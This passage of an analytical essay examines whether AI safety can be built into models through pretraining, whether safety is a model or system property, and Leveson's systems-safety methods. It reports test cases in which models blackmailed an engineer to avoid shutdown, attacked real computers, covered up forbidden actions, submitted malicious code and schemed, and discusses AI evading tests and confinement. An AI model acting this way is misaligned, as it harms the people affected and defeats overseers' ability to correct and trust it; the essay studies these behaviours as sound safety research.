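The model trained only on harmless text did worse than the one trained on all the text. Maini and colleagues think this is because it had never been trained on harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it.

For the last row of the table, the team also scattered a warning tag through harmful text during pretraining. When the model generates text, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. The model's parameters hold the link between harmful text and the tag, but the search is separate code that runs around the model. By Sun and colleagues' test, the search belongs to the system, and people who download the model can leave it out. The fall from 38.8% to 20.0%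 is therefore a better measure than the last row of what early training did for the model itself.

The tag also allowed an unusually direct comparison between adding safety early and adding it late. When the team introduced the tag only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the maths training, almost four times as many as when the tag had been used since pretraining. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the early version was presumably trained on far more tagged text.

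O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering worked for biology because precise facts appear in a small number of documents, so developers can remove the facts by removing those documents. They suggest that it failed here because willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on precise facts, and because a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to avoid it.

Sam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, then varied when safety material entered pretraining. They trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the beginning, after 20% of the training or after 60%. Until then, the model read only harmless text. With ordinary text generation, the models that got the safety material after 20% or 60% were often safer than the one that had it from the beginning. With the search procedure,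 starting at the beginning worked best. A model that starts later also sees less safety material, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. But safety did not rise steadily with the amount of material, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

### What models read about AI

The text used to pretrain language models includes a lot about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models behave worse. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up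 about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AIs behaved badly under pressure, and in the other's, they behaved well.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%.

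These figures come from scenarios that the invented documents had covered, with nearly 3,000 documents per question, so the good result might reflect little more than preparation for those specific questions. But on scenarios the documents had not covered, the good documents still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad documents made no difference. The benefit also lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

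Most of the benefit came from the good documents themselves, and very little from adding them early. After post-training, a model trained on these documents throughout its training chose badly 13.2% of the time without the extra instruction. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of training before post-training, and on about a tenth as many, chose badly 15.2% of the time.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, suggests that early training matters. Its models, some with 3 billion parameters, were trained from the first token on text about the character their developers wanted. Midtraining on similar text then lowered a misalignment score from 67.1% to 56.9%, but it had little effect on models that had not been trained on the early text. Early training was not enough by itself either. At the end of pretraining, the early-trained model scored 52.1% on a test of the desired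 values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a gap that chance could explain. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training.

Other research has also produced mixed results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that the effects of midtraining survived later reinforcement learning in some experiments, but in another they tended to disappear once developers trained the model to reason at length. Tice and colleagues did not try that kind of training, which leading companies now use routinely. They found that their good documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general.

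### Late training that carried over

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that leading models, including their own Claude 4 family, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, and that some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to gaps in post-training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had used chats without tools. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

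This supports the idea that safety added late is shallow, but the team then fixed much of the problem with more late training. The experiments measured how often models chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose sizes Anthropic has not published.

Training Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in very similar tests lowered its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on test-like examples did little to improve the models' behaviour in a broader audit.

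The team had more success training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Nobody threatens Claude in these conversations, and Claude has no tools to misuse. Yet 3 million tokens of them improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

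These gains lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmlessness. It was therefore a much weaker test than training on unrelated maths problems, which undid post-training in Maini and colleagues' models, or the deliberate retraining in *Deep Ignorance*. Kutasov and colleagues provide good evidence that late training can carry over to new situations, but much less evidence that it is hard to remove.

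Anthropic's researchers still consider the problem unsolved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He writes that researchers increasingly need to study models' inner workings to understand such behaviour, catch it as it happens and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Late training can generalise well, but developers can't yet predict which late training will. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and were surprised both by how little the most obvious one achieved and by how much an apparently less relevant one did.

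Their work also suggests that the usual contrast between early and late training confuses timing with the type of text, since early training generally uses documents and late training generally uses conversations. Kutasov and colleagues gave a finished base model the same information about Claude's constitution in both forms, and the model learned it better from the documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which tried to teach models compassion, also favours documents, though it acknowledges that its comparison was not clean. Some of the apparent advantage of early training may therefore come from documents, which developers can also use late.

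### Early, built in or understood

Safety "by design" can mean safety that is early, built in or understood. These experiments mostly test whether early safety is also built in. It largely is for precise knowledge, at least in small models, but much less reliably for behaviour. A developer who starts early still has to check whether the effect survives later training.

Developers can even make an early safety measure removable on purpose. Anthropic has studied a form of pretraining that confines dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and harmful ends, to separate modules that developers can switch on or off. This measure starts about as early as any could, but whether it is built in depends on who can switch the modules on or off.

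The experiments have much less to do with whether anyone *understands* the resulting safety, which is what Russell's premises are about. Filtering comes closest to safety that people understand, because the builders can at least say why the model lacks the filtered knowledge. Changes in behaviour are harder to explain. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues have only a tentative explanation, that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations. Lindsey's team aimed for years to explain completely how models work, but has turned towards research that should help with safety within 18 months.

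Without that understanding, developers have to rely on how often a model misbehaves in a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their tests is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". The tests also cover models rather than the products people build from them. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to use tools. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given the right page, which a search tool is designed to find.

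## Whether a model can be safe on its own

The experiments on early and late training all assumed that a model itself can be more or less safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this assumption is mostly wrong. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context.

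### The phishing email

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts that are missing from the model's input.
2. A model can respond only to its input.
3. So a model often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one.
4. So developers cannot prevent misuse by working on the model alone.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose a thief asks a model for a short note that reminds an accountant a project is due on Friday and asks her to open the attached schedule. A manager at her firm might type the same request. Only the attachments differ, and neither person shows the attachment to the model.

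Training cannot make a model refuse a thief more often than an honest person when it receives the same words from both. If one such request in a thousand comes from a thief, a model with a 90% chance of stopping him would also turn away about 899 of the 999 honest people.

Misusing a model in this way doesn't require a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get past a model's safety training). Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask is ordinary synthetic biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use the outputs. For example, an email scanner can inspect the attachment. A company that hosts a model can also look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which they think is far easier than judging each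 request as it arrives.

The step from 3 to 4 needs a further premise, because a developer can always train a model to refuse a whole category of requests. Whether that is justified depends on how much legitimate use it would prevent. This issue came up when Narayanan and Kapoor corrected their essay, which had originally listed sexual images of people who had not consented as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that a model has no information about who has consented, so it is in the same position as with the email. They withdrew the exception but still thought it worthwhile for a model to refuse to make any nude images, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

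They kept two exceptions. One is child sexual abuse material, which is wrong to produce however it is used. The other is copyrighted text that a model has memorised, though this one is doubtful because the law often allows quoting a passage for one purpose and not for another. Even the clear exception is difficult in practice. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing safety techniques assume more data access and openness than work on such material allows.

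Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also set aside the harm people suffer by relying on flawed medical or legal advice, where they think it makes sense to study models. But even sound advice can harm some people. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in both fields had invented profiles of people who might ask such questions, some of them poor, ill or isolated. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The answers scored about 5 (safe) when the rater had no information about the user, but the same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when it rated them for highly vulnerable users. Nobody checked these ratings against human experts' judgement, so the exact numbers mean little,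 but the drop appeared with all three models and in both subjects. The first premise therefore seems to hold well beyond misuse.

### Disks, laptops and aeroplanes

Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, makes a stronger claim in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), arguing that systems can be safe or unsafe but components cannot. He says calling a model safe is like saying that seven is heavier than four. He compares a model to a hard disk. A hospital that keeps its only copy of its patient records on one disk has an unsafe system, but the same disk may be part of a safe system if the hospital also copies the records to data centres in different regions. His AI example is a model used in an app that can answer only "hot dog" or "not hot dog". A wrong answer in the app hurts nobody, but the same model would be much more dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural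 emergency room with no doctor checking them.

Andrew Ng (2025) says much the same about applications in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*. He argues that a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe, because whether it is safe depends on how somebody uses it, and that AI is the same kind of general-purpose technology.

But a laptop can be unsafe whatever its owner uses it for. In 2006 Dell recalled about four million laptop batteries because they could catch fire. Ng accepts a similar point about aeroplanes, saying that a plane is unsafe if it has a large chance of mishap even with an attentive and skilled pilot. We can apply the same test to a language model. If a model invents a drug dose when a careful nurse asks it a clear question, the fault lies in the model rather than in how she used it. A law teacher made a similar objection in the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's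 newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, arguing that people have misused planes and painkillers terribly, but societies still regulate both so that they are safe in ordinary use.

Snover's claim about components has the same weakness. A discussion of *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod that meets the safety standard for a particular part of a car. An engineer can sensibly call the rod safe, meaning that it won't snap under the loads that cars of that kind will put on it. Snover wants AI components to come with measured failure rates, as hard disks do, and he calls this the most important unsolved problem in the field. So he does want claims about components, and objects only to calling the components "safe".

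Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, goes further and calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. He argues that software becomes unsafe once it is so complex that nobody knows what it should and should not do, which is close to Russell's premise about understanding. But he also calls frontier models "unsafe-by-design", and if Snover is right about components, calling a model unsafe is as confused as calling it safe. The claim makes more sense if Dobbe means that nobody can vouch for these models across the enormous range of products that companies build on them.

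### Where safety lies and where to work on it

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or the deployment context. He thinks that choosing takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out one or the other don't help. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) supports him. It describes how developers can limit what an AI does through the training data, the model's parameters, and the filters and controls around the deployed model. It recommends combining these three kinds of control because each fails in its own way when used alone. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, withstood retraining but failed when somebody put the missing facts in the prompt.

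O'Keefe is right about interventions, but this doesn't show that safety is a property of models, as his title suggests it is. Herd immunity is a property of a population, not of any one person, yet nurses create it by vaccinating people one at a time. Similarly, safety might be a property only of whole systems, even if retraining the model were always the best way to improve safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has the opposite problem. Its title is about which things can be safe, but its first recommendation, that defences against misuse should mainly be outside models, is about where to work. The recommendation is supported by the narrower point that models lack the information they would need to recognise misuse, not by the title. Another of their readers noticed a related confusion between the claim that a model's properties aren't enough to ensure safety and the claim that they can't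 make anything unsafe. The phishing example supports only the first claim.

### Fragile, poisonous, safe

Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it purely because of what the thing is like, and extrinsic if it depends on how the thing interacts with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives mass as an example of an intrinsic property and weight as an example of an extrinsic one. A bag of sugar has the same mass on the Moon as on Earth, but only about a sixth of the weight. On a quick reading, Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is extrinsic, like weight, while their opponents think it is intrinsic, like mass.

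A better comparison is with fragility. Fragility is a disposition, meaning it concerns what a thing *would* do under certain conditions. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if somebody struck it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, everyday words for dispositions often leave part of the condition unstated. "Arsenic is poisonous" usually means that it poisons humans who swallow it. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, but this doesn't mean that only meals, and not foods, can be poisonous. "Safe" leaves even more unstated, since people who call a model safe rarely say for whom, against which harms, or what the model is connected to.

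The philosopher David Lewis held that exact duplicates have the same dispositions if they are subject to the same laws of nature. Copies of a model are about as close to exact duplicates as manufactured things get. On Lewis's view, the models in the children's tutor, the pharmacy tool and the coding agent all have the same dispositions, and only the conditions differ. Sydney Shoemaker offered a counterexample. His key can open his front door, but it loses that ability if somebody changes the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed. Lewis's defenders reply that the key's disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, takes their side, partly because we would say that an object kept its dispositions even if nothing else existed.

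We don't need to settle this dispute, because both descriptions of the key are useful for AI. "This model is safe in our pharmacy" is a system-level claim, like "this key opens my front door", and it may stop being true when the pharmacy updates its ordering software. "This model is safe in any tool where a pharmacist approves every order" is a model-level claim, like "this key opens locks of this type".

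Lewis also points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that when two things would produce an effect together, we can attribute the disposition to either of them or to the pair. His example is a disc that would look yellow to him. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two are disposed to interact, and normally it does not matter which. Similarly, we can say that a model is dangerous in an emergency room, that the emergency room is vulnerable to the model's mistakes, or that the combination is dangerous. Snover accepts only the last of these, but he gives no good reason for rejecting the others.

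Guardrails also have a parallel in this literature. A wine glass packed in thick padding won't break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say the padding *masks* the glass's disposition to break. A filter does the same for a model that would otherwise give dangerous answers, and somebody may remove either protection. Some philosophers instead say the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its padding. Either way, a description of the glass is useful only if it includes the padding, just as a safety score is useful only if the testers report which filters they left on.

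### Safe over which contexts?

We can make the unstated parts explicit with a formula. Let *m* be a model and *c* a context, which here means everything around the model, including the prompts, tools and filters as well as the users and surroundings. Write *c*[*m*] for the system we get by placing *m* in *c*. Let *C* be a set of contexts and *S* a specification. Then:

> Model *m* is safe over *C*, with respect to *S*, if *c*[*m*] meets *S* for every *c* in *C*.

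Snover's question about the hard disk is then incomplete rather than meaningless. Once somebody names the contexts and the specification, a claim that a model is safe is either true or false, and people can look for evidence. The claim is system-level if *C* contains only one context and becomes more model-level as *C* grows, so the difference is one of degree.

The formula also shows how much the model contributes to safety. Almost any model would be safe in the hot-dog app, because the context provides nearly all of the safety. A model that behaves well in many different contexts, including ones with weak filters, contributes much more.

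Adding contexts to *C* can only make the claim harder to satisfy. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of meeting *S* in each context, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting *S* in every one of 100 contexts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 500 contexts it is less than 1%. Real failures aren't independent, since a flaw in a model will probably show up in many contexts. But success in one context doesn't guarantee success in the next, as the experiments with tools and scaffolds showed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that a model may also receive updates that the system's owner doesn't control, which would change *m* while *c* stays the same.

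For some choices of *C*, no model can satisfy the claim. Suppose *C* includes both the thief and the manager, and *S* requires that honest people get their emails and that nobody robs the accountant. The model receives the same input in both contexts but would have to write the email for the manager and refuse the thief. More generally, no model is safe over *C* if two contexts in *C* give it the same input but *S* requires a different output in each. This is a more precise version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

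Since training can't help, people have to change something else. They can relax *S* and accept some thefts or unnecessary refusals. They can remove the thief from *C*, perhaps by offering the model only to trusted employees. Or they can add an email scanner, which changes the contexts so that the model can write the email in both cases without anyone losing money.

The formula also explains why child sexual abuse material is an exception. A specification that forbids it requires the same thing of the model in every context, so it never creates this kind of conflict. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that work on frontier models typically concerns general dangers of this kind, such as instructions for making bombs, which don't depend on a particular application. They call this "upstream" safety, and its claims are about a few behaviours in a very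 wide range of contexts. Makers of self-driving cars, by contrast, assess "downstream" safety, which covers everything that might go wrong in a narrow range of contexts, defined by the type of road, speed and weather.

The AI company Cohere describes the safety of one model as a property of both the model and the system around it. According to *Command A* (2025), when customers run the model outside Cohere, the company controls neither the standing instructions nor the deployment context, and it aims only for a core set of safe behaviours. When Cohere deploys the model for a business, the instructions can also select one of two safety modes. The stricter mode rules out certain topics entirely.

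An application can have its own safety requirements without needing its own model, because *S* applies to the whole system. A bank can often make the system meet *S* by changing *c*, for instance by adding ten lines of code that limit transfers. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers worried that if every application has its own requirements, no company can use an off-the-shelf model, and each will have to spend a hundred million dollars training its own. This would follow if the model had to meet the requirements by itself.

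No model is safe in every context. Even a model that never outputs anything would fail if a hospital relied on it to raise the alarm when a patient stopped breathing. So if "safe" means safe in every context, Snover is right that no model can be safe, but by that definition no hard disk can be safe either.

### Models that see more

The phishing argument depends on two contexts looking the same to the model. That was a natural assumption in early 2024, when most people used models through a chat window. An agent that writes the email and also builds the fake login page can see the malicious part. Memory, search tools and file access help a model tell contexts apart, and developers can then train it to treat them differently.

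How much this helps depends partly on the users. Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which users' questions included one, three or five facts about themselves. For highly vulnerable users, the safety ratings rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the rating when the rater knew nothing about the user. People said they would mention mostly the same facts that professionals considered most relevant, so choosing better facts would probably not have helped much. The experiment did not cover long conversations or models that remember earlier ones.

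A model also has to act on what it sees. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models 351 dilemmas, each with and without an update that reversed which action was safe. For example, leaving a running file server alone is usually safe, but not if malware is encrypting the files. When models had chosen correctly without the update, they stuck to the same choice after it 32.4% of the time on average, compared with 15.1% on similar questions about common sense. The rate on the dilemmas ranged from 16% for Qwen3-32B to 78% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the models had understood the update. In a sample of written answers from eleven of them, ten models mentioned it every time.

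More context helps much less against people who want to deceive the model. A thief can build the fake page himself and ask the model only to write a polite reminder. He can also lie. The updates in Choi and Kwon's dilemmas were true, but a saboteur could use the same words to make an agent shut down a healthy server. Some of the models rejected the updates as fabricated, which was a mistake in the experiment but might be wise elsewhere.

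The system would be safer if it checked the facts itself. Choi and Kwon tested this in 24 scenarios where an agent was about to take an action that the situation had made harmful. Standard guardrails, which examined only the proposed action, caught none of the 24. A checker that also examined the situation caught all of them and raised no false alarms. The test was small, but the result is what one would expect from the phishing argument.

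### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers controls part of every context in which people use it. It can apply the same filters everywhere, keep records and close accounts. If it releases the weights, *C* grows to include anything anyone decides to build with them, even if the model is unchanged, and the company can't remove any of those contexts afterwards.

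Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if safety is not mainly a model property, open and closed releases may not differ much in safety. But their argument seems to imply the opposite, because if safety depends so heavily on context, it should matter a great deal who controls the context. They do count companies' ability to monitor the use of closed models as a potentially notable advantage. Their suggestion works best where potential victims control the defences, as when an email scanner protects an accountant no matter which model wrote the email.

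"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) calls for comparing open and closed models separately for each kind of misuse, by asking how much risk a release adds to what people can already do. It judged the added risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for nonconsensual sexual images. Models have since become much better at finding vulnerabilities, so the first assessment needs to be redone.

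People who download a model can also retrain it. Philosophers who study dispositions have a similar example called an electro-fink, a device attached to a dead wire that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Someone who inspected only the wire would call it harmless. Retraining similarly changes a model before it is used in the new context, so a claim about the original *m* does not cover the result. A developer's promise about an open-weight model therefore has to cover the other models that people could cheaply make from it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a claim of this kind when they retrained their filtered models.

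### Models with harmful aims

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers asked about a model that does something malicious without anyone telling it to. The reader wrote that users would like to know that a model isn't going to try to kill them, "and this seems a model property".

The phishing argument doesn't apply to a model with harmful aims. The model that writes the phishing email lacks a fact, but a model with harmful aims may have all the facts it needs, and more would only make it more dangerous. It would do harm in most contexts that gave it some power to act, and for the same reason each time. Calling such a model dangerous is as reasonable as calling arsenic poisonous. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argue that a thing has a disposition if it would show that disposition in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases. By that standard, a model can be dangerous even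 if it is harmless in some contexts, whereas the formula counts a model as safe only if it passes in every context in *C*.

The evidence about a model's aims still comes from systems. When researchers reported that models had schemed in tests, critics replied that the models did so only because of their instructions. *AI as systems, not just models* answers that a model does nothing without a prompt, just as a car engine won't start until someone turns the key. The tests show that some *systems* behave deceptively. A single test therefore establishes only that the model deceives people in one context. To show that the model has an aim, researchers would need to see it pursue the same end in contexts that have little else in common.

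Snover thinks that even a superintelligent model would be harmless inside the hot-dog app, but this is true only as long as the app restricts it to two answers. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that advanced AI would be hard to confine, because it might manipulate the people developing it or exploit weaknesses in the hardware. If so, *C* has to include the contexts that a model could get itself into as well as those that people choose for it. Models have already acted outside the settings that testers intended. The Claude agents did so in the hacking exercise, and so did a model that submitted malicious code to a real software project during a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute.

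Korzekwa mainly criticises a common approach to regulation in which a company develops a product, evaluates it, and then either releases it or keeps working on it. He gives two reasons why this fails for advanced AI. One is that tests don't reliably show how an AI will behave later. He cites an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Ofria tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, while reproducing faster and faster outside it. They were simple programs with no intention of fooling him, but an AI with harmful aims would have a reason to behave the same way.

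Korzekwa's other reason is that a dangerous AI could do serious harm before anyone releases it. A car with faulty brakes threatens the public only once somebody drives it on a public road, but an AI can affect the outside world during training or testing if it has internet access or can influence the staff who work with it. So for a very capable model, *C* has to include the developer's computers and offices. The developer also needs some reason to think the model is safe there before there is a finished model to test.

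## How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, has long argued that making each part of a system safe doesn't make the whole system safe. She sees safety as an emergent property, which engineers can find and control only by studying how the parts interact. Nobody can test a model in every context it might end up in, and if she is right, developers can't get around this by making the model, the tools and the filters safe separately and then connecting them.

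### What "emergent" means

A mechanic could inspect every car in a traffic jam and find nothing wrong with any of them. The jam exists because of how the cars affect one another. Leveson (2020) points out in *Safety III* that emergent properties can still have ordinary explanations. She can explain why Interstate 5 in Seattle jams every weekday at rush hour, but only by describing how the cars interact.

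In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) define the word a little differently, calling a property emergent if people can describe it simply at the level of the whole but only clumsily at the level of the parts. By this definition, somebody with enough patience could describe the traffic jam car by car. Neither definition makes emergence mysterious or implies that the parts don't matter. Leveson accepts that a component can have hazards of its own, such as sharp edges or toxic materials. She argues that the whole may be unsafe even if every component passes inspection, which is a more modest claim than Snover's that components cannot be safe at all.

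### Safety and reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements for a given time under given conditions. A component fails when it doesn't meet its requirements. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety" and that accidents can happen even when no component fails.

A system can be unsafe even when every part meets its requirements, because the requirements may be wrong. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs produced brief, spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, and the software treated these as a sign of landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Both parts met their requirements. Such signals were normal for those legs, and the software's requirements treated them as a sign that the craft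 had landed.

Reliability isn't necessary for safety either, because some failures are harmless. A lift that stops at the slightest fault is unreliable but fairly safe. An operator who ignores a procedure is also unreliable, but prevents an accident if following the procedure would have caused one. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank will burst less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage will be worse.

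Leveson extends the argument to whole systems with the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its products while poisoning its neighbours. If the plant's requirements include releasing nothing toxic, however, then it is unreliable. Engineers could therefore make reliability and safety coincide by writing every safety need into the specification, but they would first have to identify those needs, which they cannot do from reliability figures.

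### From chains to loops

Investigators have traditionally described an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, the tank bursts and the fragments injure workers. Engineers then try to break the chain, perhaps by coating the metal or putting up a screen to catch fragments. This approach works well for tanks, but it can mislead people about accidents in organisations.

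*Safety-III*, a later paper by Leveson on healthcare, describes a real case in which a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. An investigator looking for the start of the chain of events would stop at the nurse. But the operation was a new kind, and the nurse had never needed to give the drug in similar cases. Nobody had told her about the change, the electronic record did not show whose job it was, and everyone involved thought somebody else was doing it. The hospital had the same accident three times before anyone analysed it in this way.

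Leveson's alternative to the chain is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An analyst begins with the constraints that must hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and identifies what enforces each one, which is usually a control loop. In a control loop, a controller (a person, program or organisation) acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. To choose its actions well, the controller needs a *process model*, a set of assumptions about how the process works and what state it is in. Loops can also form a hierarchy, as when a regulator controls an airline, the airline's managers control its crews, and the crews control the aircraft.

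In STAMP, an accident happens when these loops do not enforce a constraint. This can happen because a part breaks, or because the process model doesn't match reality, as when everyone in the hospital assumed somebody else was giving the drug. The *STPA Handbook* lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to take a needed action, take one that causes a hazard, take one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it too long.

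### A landing in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in a storm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*.

An airliner slows down on the runway using wheel brakes, spoilers and thrust reversers. Spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift, which presses the wheels onto the ground, and reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Using reversers in the air is dangerous, so the A320's software kept them locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed. The main sign of a landing was that the aircraft's weight had compressed the legs of the landing gear.

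Another crew had just reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the pilot therefore approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed, and touched down very lightly. The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left wheels touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, according to a copy of the official report at the University of Bielefeld. The software did not unlock the spoilers and reversers until then, when the aircraft was still moving at 154 knots (about 285 kilometres an hour).

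STAMP breaks the accident down like this:

| Part of the loop | In Warsaw |
|---|---|
| Constraints | No reverse thrust in the air; full braking once on the ground |
| Controllers | The pilots, and software that could overrule them |
| Feedback to the software | Compression of the landing gear's legs |
| The software's process model | "In the air" until both legs compress |
| Unsafe control action | Withholding spoilers and reversers for nine seconds |

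The sensors correctly reported that the left leg had not compressed, the software followed its rule, and the pilot followed the manual on speed. Polish investigators still named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design of the braking system as an additional factor. An analyst using STAMP would also ask why pilots who could tell they were on the ground could not override the software. According to Leveson, the designers added the lock to guard against a pilot's mistake and did not allow for every condition an airport might have. The software enforced the first constraint so strictly that it violated the second. The software on Mars made the opposite error by treating a craft in the air as if it had landed.

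STAMP explains such accidents well, but this is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because almost any accident looks like a failure to enforce some constraint once people know which constraint mattered. A better test is whether analysts who use STAMP find hazards in advance that others miss. Leveson, who is not a neutral judge of her own tools, says that evaluations have shown them to be much more effective than older ones.

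### From aircraft to AI

In 2022, Roel Dobbe, who called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron, drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. They are based on the idea that technical choices about a model or algorithm cannot by themselves make an AI system safe. Analysts also have to consider how people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it.

Kroll and colleagues apply the same idea to how companies now evaluate AI, treating a model's scores on tests of fairness, safety or alignment as facts about a component. In their view, good scores are necessary but don't establish that anything built with the model is safe. One of their examples is a program that chose patients for extra medical care in the United States. It used the cost of patients' healthcare to estimate how ill they were. But less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions,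 so the program underestimated their needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

In another of their examples, Boeing reused a subsystem from a military tanker in the 737 MAX and argued to regulators that its success in the tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, and nobody told the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A company makes much the same argument when it cites a model's record as a chatbot to show that an agent built on it is safe. That argument would have failed badly in Yu and colleagues' toy bank.

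Kroll and colleagues define an "AI system" so broadly that it includes an organisation's culture and even "political-economic forces". These can all contribute to an accident, but nobody could finish analysing a system that contains them. Leveson's method is more manageable because it starts from particular losses and includes only what is relevant to them. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. Their cases don't justify this, because none involves a component that might work against the people controlling it.

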